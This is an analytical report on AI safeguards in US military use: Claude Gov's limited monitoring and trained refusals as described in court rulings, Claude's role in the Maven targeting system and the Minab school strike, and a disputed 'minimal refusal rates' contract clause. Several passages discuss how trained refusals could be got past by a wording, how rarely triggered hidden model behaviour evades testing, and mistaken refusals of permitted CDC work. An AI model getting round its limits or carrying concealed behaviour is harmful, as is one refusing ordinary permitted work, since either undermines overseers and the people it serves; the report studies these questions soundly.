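Suppliers are also free to decline to build a product, though nobody regards this as a veto. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The government could look for another builder. Declining to build a product is clearer than promising to restrain one, but it offers little protection when a general-purpose model can do part of the same job.

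The emergency argument supports a narrower power than the one Google reportedly granted. A contract could let a named official override a filter immediately, as long as the system recorded the override and an inspector general reviewed it within days. The officer under missile attack would get her answer, and an agency that wanted the filter off permanently would have to explain why to someone outside its chain of command. The reported terms do not require such a record.

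## Claude Gov in court: restrictions trained into the model

Claude Gov is a group of Claude models for national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov had no blocking filter that the Pentagon could ask Anthropic to loosen. The fullest public account of its safeguards is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin signed the order on August 27 in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over being designated a supply-chain risk.

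### What Claude Gov left out

The public version of Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov has only some of them. The first layer is training, which makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. The public version's second layer monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that records a risk score for prompts. It can't block an answer or affect how the model behaves, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

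If the analyst with her table of phone locations had used Claude Gov, her question might have left a high score in a log. She would still have gotten an answer unless the model's training led it to refuse. An inspector with access to the log might have caught her later, but Anthropic would not have known.

The third layer is the usage policy. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platforms had fewer restrictions than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin calls the policy a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

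This largely supports OpenAI's charge that other labs had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic was then the main supplier of such models, and it relied mostly on the customer's promise to keep Claude Gov within its two red lines. The classifiers OpenAI has promised to run are unproven, but they would be a control that Claude Gov lacked.

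Amodei told his employees that safety layers like OpenAI's were mostly theater, while Anthropic was selling the Pentagon a thinner one. Anthropic can be faulted more for weak protection than for theater, because it presented its red lines as contract terms and didn't claim that software would enforce them. But its public stand did not mean that Claude *could not* be used for surveillance.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

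The Pentagon's case against Anthropic assumed that the company had far more control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In a declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do something like this.

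Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts and can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The model doesn't change with use, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. Instead, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the Pentagon lets it replace the old one.

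Anthropic had an obvious interest in looking powerless in this lawsuit, but the government produced no evidence that the company had more control than it claimed, and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own brief. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's admission that it was powerless was also awkward for a company that sells itself on safety, which makes the admission more believable.

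The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by hiding unwanted behavior in it. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on prompts that mimic real tasks, and that the government had offered nothing to show those tests were inadequate.

Such tests find common problems much more easily than rare ones. If a model refuses one in 1,000 mission prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts should produce about ten refusals and will almost certainly reveal the problem. The same test has only about a 1% chance of finding misbehavior triggered by a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million. The fear of a hidden change therefore has some basis, but it applies to every supplier. Tests are good at finding the kind of refusals that Anthropic openly trains into its models.

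The declarations are less reassuring for anyone who relies on Claude Gov to protect the red lines. Because the model is static, the Pentagon can't switch off its refusals and Anthropic can't strengthen them. If an officer finds a wording that gets past them, it will keep working until the Pentagon accepts a new model. Anthropic probably won't find out, and the Pentagon can reject a stricter replacement.

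### The refusals on record

The clearest documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency that was using the wrong version of Claude in 2025. It had the general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The order doesn't describe the prompts, but a public health agency's questions about dangerous diseases could easily resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

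These were ordinary false alarms from a model tuned for the general public. They suggest that Claude Gov, which Anthropic tailored to government work, would have refused less.

Neither of the government's two other complaints involved a refusal by the model. One concerned an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the raid in Venezuela. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

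The other complaint concerned a meeting on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. The criticism is fair, since an emergency allows little time. But the Pentagon would have been asking for permission under the contract. There was no filter to unlock, so an officer could have gone ahead without calling, unless the model itself refused.

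Amodei's emails to Michael also gave a technical reason for the limit on surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". OpenAI's March wording, which prohibits only intentional surveillance, wouldn't cover that mistake.

### Judge Lin's ruling

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which deals with the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks. In her view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by arguing openly and stubbornly over contract terms.

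She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he didn't discuss any in his letters to the committees. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract.

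Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled for the government on a separate claim about presidential power and on claims against several agencies. She also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

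### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges in that order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

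The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used. Its wording is close to the first law's, but the differences decided the case.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
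| Does it cover Anthropic's open restrictions? | No, according to Judge Lin | Yes, according to two of three appeals judges |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulated" the design and operation of Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The National Law Review explains that the majority did not think "manipulate" always implies a bad motive. On this reading, the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons. The words "adversary" and "subvert" in the first law suggest a hostile motive more clearly than "manipulate" does, so the majority accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find no such motive under that law.

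According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and the dispute over the overseas operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. It adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, so the court relied on the original training and on updates that Anthropic could in theory supply.

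Katsas's phrase "willing and able" is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can't enforce its policy technologically. Katsas's phrase refers to Anthropic's ability to shape the model before delivery, while Lin's finding concerns the period after delivery, when Anthropic can do nothing to it.

Training is still a poor way to enforce the red line on surveillance, because a model that can't distinguish the two Ohio searches will refuse the permitted one as often as the forbidden one. A safety layer can be too weak to stop misuse and still disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic could have as little power as it says, and the Pentagon could still have reason to fear a refusal at a bad time.

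The strongest argument for the majority is that a supplier's motive makes no difference to someone waiting for a missile defense system to respond. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. That risk is a good reason to avoid depending on such a supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat when the Pentagon can test for refusals and buy something else.

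The majority thought ending the contracts in the usual way would not have been enough. It accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It also doubted that the label had done much extra harm to a company reportedly worth more than $900 billion.

The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about why the Pentagon acted. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy without retaliating, and concluded that the failed contract talks were the cause. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same relationship, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone and the threat of a designation came only after the argument became public. Her explanation accounts better for the speed of the designation and for Michael's friendly email, while the majority's fits the fact that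 Anthropic had never lost a contract over its advocacy alone.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it. If an office rule forbids "stealing, forging or otherwise altering" records, nobody would apply it to a clerk who corrects a misspelled name. She would likewise limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, in line with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

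The majority's reading does make the word "maliciously" nearly redundant. Introducing an unwanted function into a product already manipulates its design, so if any manipulation counts, Congress didn't need to specify the malicious kind. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other, so it must have wanted the "any person" law to reach further. But that phrase only widens the group of people whose acts count. It doesn't settle which acts count, and on that question Henderson seems to have the better argument.

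She also wrote that, under the majority's ruling, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must either "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Which safeguards a supplier can afford

After the September ruling, Judge Lin's ruling offers other suppliers much less reassurance. The most durable safeguards are now the riskiest for a supplier to offer, because the Pentagon may exclude a company for training a limit into its model and has much less reason to exclude one that lets it remove the limit.

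| Safeguard | Can the Pentagon get it removed? | Risk of exclusion under the majority's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a closed model | Only if the supplier retrains the model | High, since the court upheld an exclusion on this ground |
| Classifier under the supplier's control, as OpenAI describes | Only if the supplier agrees | Probably as high, since the supplier can also change it after delivery |
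| Filter that the supplier must help loosen, as Google reportedly agreed | Yes | Low in practice |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | Yes, by further training | Low in practice |
| Contract term with nothing technical behind it | Only by agreement, though it can be ignored | Unclear, since the majority stressed Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms |

OpenAI's position shows how much depends on the Pentagon's discretion. If OpenAI's description of its safety stack is accurate, the company can do more to a running system than Anthropic could to Claude Gov. Yet the Pentagon chose OpenAI, which had given it less reason to expect a conflict by accepting "all lawful purposes." The Pentagon's view might change the first time a classifier blocks something important.

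The law could reach much more ordinary products. The National Law Review suggests that the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or an app developer because it can send out updates. These examples come from a law firm, and the court did not rule on them. If the firm is right, the government could designate even a supplier whose filter the Pentagon can loosen, because the supplier could still change the product in other ways. Such a supplier is safer only because the Pentagon has little motive to act against it.

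The holding has limits. It doesn't make trained restrictions illegal, and Anthropic can still sell Claude with them to everyone else. The defense secretary still has to find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The majority could also point to past refusals and a dispute over a real operation, which might not exist in another company's case. The ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's permanent injunction also remains in place, as a second article in the National Law Review notes.

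A supplier could try to reduce the risk by listing every category of request its model refuses and letting the Pentagon test the model against the list. That would address much of the worry that a system might unexpectedly fail to engage. It might not be a complete defense, because the supplier would still have "manipulated" the model, as the majority uses the word. But the Pentagon might find it harder to show that a refusal it had already tested was an unacceptable risk.

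Not every company could take that financial risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic can probably survive that, but a smaller company that sells mainly to the military might not, so it has a strong incentive to offer only restrictions that the Pentagon can remove.

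On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model with restrictions it disliked, but it would need evidence of subversion or deception to use this law to keep that model out of its contractors' work.

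## Claude in the Maven targeting system: human review as a safeguard

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about much else, but both say that having a person make the final decision protects against a bad strike. The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the day after Anthropic lost its government business, put that protection under heavy strain. American forces fought the war with Claude still running inside their main targeting software.

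### What Maven does and where Claude sits in it

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and surveillance feeds, into one picture that commanders use to choose targets, coordinate strikes and follow an operation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven is in the middle of the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Intelligence about a site goes into Maven, which helps staff compare the site with others and rank it. Lawyers, commanders and launch crews handle the later steps.

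Claude is one component of Maven. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two unnamed sources said that Maven, together with Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian as reporting that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

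All of this describes the combined system, in which Claude may have picked out sites itself or only summarized reports about sites that other software and analysts had found. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses Maven with "Claude and other AI tools" to help generate "points of interest". Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official claimed xAI's Grok was also used in the strikes.

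There is good evidence that Claude played some part in the campaign, but almost none about what it did for any particular target. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6.

### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon's internal report has been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. Most of the public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

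Those officials blame old intelligence first. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a legitimate military target, according to Just Security. Walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows bright paint, a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

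Several later checks could have caught the mistake. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalize targets. Maven cut the time staff spent working on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten people at Centcom, and nobody from those units reviewed the site. United Nations investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

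The officials also told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a somewhat different account from CNN. CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if some staff never saw the warnings that others dismissed, but the public record doesn't show whether either was the case.

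Neither account mentions an error by Claude. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-based tools. The institute itself infers that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause. That seems plausible, since the wrong label was years older than Claude, but Claude could still have played a smaller role, such as ranking the site or repeating its label in a summary.

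In June, three months after the deadliest American targeting error for children this century, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude, which was in the targeting platform, had played a role. He said, "we don't know exactly how these models were used." His answer is consistent with the court record on Claude Gov, according to which Anthropic cannot read the customer's prompts. The strike is good evidence of how little a supplier can see of its model's use, but it is not evidence that Claude chose a school as a target.

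Amodei added that he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed, and that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies. He was probably right that people approved the strike, since the usual process involves several people, but he had no records of his own to check. He also said that the strike illustrates why the principle is so important. It better illustrates how little the principle guarantees, because if a person did make the final decision at Minab, the missiles hit a school even though Anthropic's condition was met.

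### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main written rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract also cites. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

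The requirement concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it even if its operator approves everything. The directive has no general rule that a person must approve each target, and it doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgment. The phrase is deliberately flexible because the time available varies. A sailor defending a ship against incoming missiles may have seconds, while planners can study a bridge for weeks. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

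Maven probably falls outside the strictest of these rules, because it proposes targets while people and other systems do the firing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that the directive does not set specific testing protocols for AI.

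Pentagon leaders can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and the deputy defense secretary approved the 2023 version. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so removing that limit would not require altering the weapons.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His memo calls for AI that respects "the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It also aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted that phrase when it announced his letter of concern about shorter testing and weaker human judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not seem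 to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public.

In April the military approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a present in which a human initiates actions and a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is about the present, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine, but it is a poor guide to what an officer's approval will mean in a few years.

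### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to announce a problem or recommended the wrong action.

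Participants with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it did not flag, while those without an aid missed about 3% of the same problems. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, participants followed it about 65% of the time, although they were free to reject it and the gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

The students in the simulator were not targeting officers, and none of them risked killing anyone. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered them advice from either a human or an AI, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then leveled off among those who knew the most.

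This result is awkward for a military that has been giving millions of people AI tools with brief training, because a short course might make a wary officer overconfident. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that training has this effect. The respondents were also members of the public, and professionals with years of imagery work may behave differently.

Automation bias doesn't by itself make a tool harmful. Suppose staff working alone pick 100 targets and get five wrong. A tool then proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 35% of the mistakes, the same share the students caught. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.3%, but the number of wrong strikes rises from five to 13 because the tool proposes ten times as many targets.

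Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon project that led to Maven, warned a workshop that officers may use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones, Manson and Chang report. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely did as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. There is little field evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, but such a comparison can't easily separate the software's effect from everything else that changes in a war.

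### When review is a real check

If an analyst spent half an hour checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the review would take 500 hours. Centcom's old civilian-harm team of ten could have finished in just over a week, while the one person left would have needed about twelve weeks. The military can do these checks before a war starts, so the pace of the strikes didn't rule them out, but it has to schedule them and keep the staff to do them. Maven's efficiency makes it attractive, but it also reduces the number of people who look at each target.

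More time helps only if the reviewer has information that the system didn't use. An officer who checks a proposed target against the database it came from will find that it matches. At Minab, the useful evidence was a recent photograph or the 2019 note, and one analyst with either could have been a better check than a long chain of approvals.

The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a strike, or at least to hold it until someone answers her question. Civilian-harm reviews had become routine before the war but were never mandatory, so planners could leave them out. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts about old intelligence had the same weakness. Officers facing a deadline will usually dismiss a warning if they can do so without giving a reason.

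Finally, the system should record who rejected which recommendation and why, so that an inspector can see whether review ever changes anything. If officers approve all 1,000 proposals, the tool may be excellent, or the officers may be what Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute calls a "rubber stamp", and an inspector can't tell which from the approvals alone. A commander could find out by slipping a few targets she knows are wrong into an exercise and counting how many her staff reject. The record also protects officers who object, because they can later prove that they did.

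Neither OpenAI's published contract language nor Google's reported terms require any of these conditions. The term "human oversight" is broad enough to include an officer who has ten seconds and a button to press, as well as one who has an hour, fresh imagery and a veto.

### A wrong answer to a permitted question

Even a perfect misuse filter would have found no misuse to block at Minab. Suppose a planner asks for Revolutionary Guard naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz, ranked by importance. The request is lawful and crosses none of the suppliers' red lines as long as people review the list, so a classifier should allow it. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the answer will contain a name, a category and coordinates, just as it would for a real one. Nothing in the request or the answer shows that the database doesn't match what is in the town.

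Trained refusals have the same blind spot, because the model is doing what its developer meant it to do. So does the usage policy, which Amodei said nobody had violated. This also weakens Anthropic's case for drawing the line at autonomous weapons. Amodei objects to them largely because current models are unreliable, but having a person approve a model's output doesn't make the model more reliable. If that person accepts two of every three wrong suggestions, review catches only a third of them.

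Protection against error needs different tools, such as accuracy tests on realistic targets, a date on every piece of intelligence, and a block on targeting any site that nobody has re-examined recently. In one respect these are easier to get than protection against misuse, because the Pentagon wants to hit the right building and has no reason to fight a supplier over it. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. Palantir has not published how many anomalies the feature misses or whether officers can switch it off when they are short of time.

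## The Pentagon contracts released to The Intercept

Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts comes from the companies that signed them. On September 8, 2026, The Intercept reported on a more independent source, more than 400 pages that the government had released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept brought the suit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the 2025 prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text.

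### What the 2025 contracts asked for

The Pentagon was buying advice as well as software. It could give the four companies test data and briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Google would also lead seminars on "responsible AI".

Through these exchanges, a supplier learns only what the military chooses to share about how it wants to use the models. The risk forecasts have a similar weakness, because each company reports on its own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest. A supplier will often be the first to know about a flaw, so its forecasts are useful, but they can't replace an outside assessment.

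All four contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would help refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone is too broad to show that Anthropic or OpenAI broke a red line, since it could cover a self-driving supply truck.

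Procurement data add little. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, listed the government's total commitment under OpenAI's main agreement as $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026, one dollar more than at the start. OpenAI had agreed to the classified deployment a month earlier, but this record shows no money for it.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most disputed passage, in a list of what OpenAI had to deliver, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document is numbered P00003, which normally means the third modification to a Pentagon contract. The Intercept also received a paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003.

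OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and took it out after OpenAI rejected it. So even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI agreed.

The February 6 paper is weaker evidence of that than it looks. It shows that OpenAI agreed to something called P00003, but a draft and a final version of the same modification would have the same number. The signatures are on a separate document, so they don't show which text the two sides agreed on.

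The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received is labeled a draft, so it is less likely that a draft was released by mistake. An official could still have picked the wrong version from a contract file, especially if nobody had labeled it. But the request for fewer refusals appears in two of the released documents, so this mistake would have had to happen twice, unless one document is a copy of the other or an attachment to it.

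A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. The confirmation probably adds little evidence beyond the release itself, since the lawyer presumably relied on the Pentagon's file. The withdrawal fits OpenAI's account if the company spotted an error and alerted the Pentagon, but it would also fit an attempt to contain an embarrassing disclosure.

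Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised an explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the government's lawyer said that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. This statement deserves more weight than a press officer's, because a lawyer who misleads the other side in a pending lawsuit risks punishment by the court. Its accuracy still depends on what the Pentagon told the lawyer.

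The Pentagon's official denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the February 6 version had contained it and a later amendment had dropped it. OpenAI's denial rules that out. Both denials concern particular wording, so neither excludes a clause with much the same meaning in other words. The February 27 amendment has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text in that section.

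OpenAI's account is probably right. It explains the lawyer's reversal, and the company would be taking a large risk by issuing a flat denial that the signed contract could disprove. But the Pentagon doesn't appear to have released the correct document since September, so the dispute remains open. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses, but its evidence here came from the government.)

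### What a low refusal rate can mean

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards", but the phrase could also have a more innocent meaning. The public version of ChatGPT refused The Intercept's request for help ranking targets for drone strikes. A military planner may need that help for lawful work, so the Pentagon could reasonably call the refusal a mistake, like the mistaken refusals the CDC encountered when it used the commercial version of Claude.

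A model can be adapted to military work without losing its limits. Anthropic customized Claude Gov for national security but kept its trained refusals (thezvi, 2026, *A Tale of Three Contracts*).

A single refusal rate doesn't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes or no longer refuses forbidden requests. Suppose again that three models each receive a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden.

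| Model | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious public model | About 10,000 | 90 of 100 | 1.01% |
| Military model that makes fewer mistakes | About 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 0.11% |
| Military model with no working limits | About 1,000 | Almost none | 0.10% |

The last model refuses one request in 1,000 whatever the request is about, so it provides no protection. Yet its overall refusal rate is almost the same as the previous model's, because forbidden requests are rare. If a contract rewarded the lowest refusal rate, this model would win despite having no working limits.

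A tester needs two sets of prompts to tell the two military models apart, one of permitted work that sounds dangerous and one of forbidden uses. The tester runs both sets on the old model and the new one and records a separate refusal rate for each set. If refusals fall on the permitted set and hold steady on the forbidden set, the developer has corrected mistakes. If refusals fall sharply on both, the developer has weakened the limits.

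Matched pairs of prompts make the comparison clearer. In one prompt, a planner asks the model to rank vehicles in a drone photograph for an officer to review. In the other, the planner asks for the same ranking but says that a program will fire at the first vehicle on the list without review. A model with a working limit on autonomous weapons should answer the first prompt and refuse the second.

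Such a test could use fairly few forbidden prompts. With 200 varied ones, a tester could measure a 90% refusal rate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall to 80%. Mistaken refusals of permitted requests are much rarer, so measuring them takes thousands of prompts.

The two sides would first have to agree on which prompts belong in the permitted set and which in the forbidden set. Under an "all lawful purposes" standard, the Pentagon could put the analysis of legally purchased phone records in the permitted set and count every refusal as a mistake. OpenAI, relying on its red line, could put the same request in the forbidden set. They could then disagree about whether the model had improved, based on the same results.

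The innocent reading of a demand for minimal refusals doesn't work for requests like the two searches in Ohio, because the developer can't reduce mistaken refusals of such requests without also reducing correct ones. The demand could therefore leave a limit on nerve-agent recipes largely intact while removing most of whatever protection refusals gave against surveillance, even if nobody at the Pentagon or OpenAI intended that.

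Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, called guardrails "negotiable" in May and said the companies view them differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A customer negotiating over guardrails can ask for fewer mistakes or weaker limits, and the three words in P00003 would cover either request.

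### The February 27 amendment

The amendment for classified networks contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all the text below the heading. The heading somewhat supports OpenAI's public account of the deal, because it shows that the contract addresses oversight in some form. But the section could either give OpenAI access to logs and control of its classifiers or set out how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI and its software.

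None of the papers The Intercept received about Google or xAI has such a section. The government had released OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not yet the equivalents for Google and xAI, so the difference is not good evidence that OpenAI negotiated protections its competitors did not. Some of those equivalents may not have existed in the spring. When the Pentagon announced its eight suppliers on May 1, an official told the Los Angeles Times that formal contracts with some of them were still to come.

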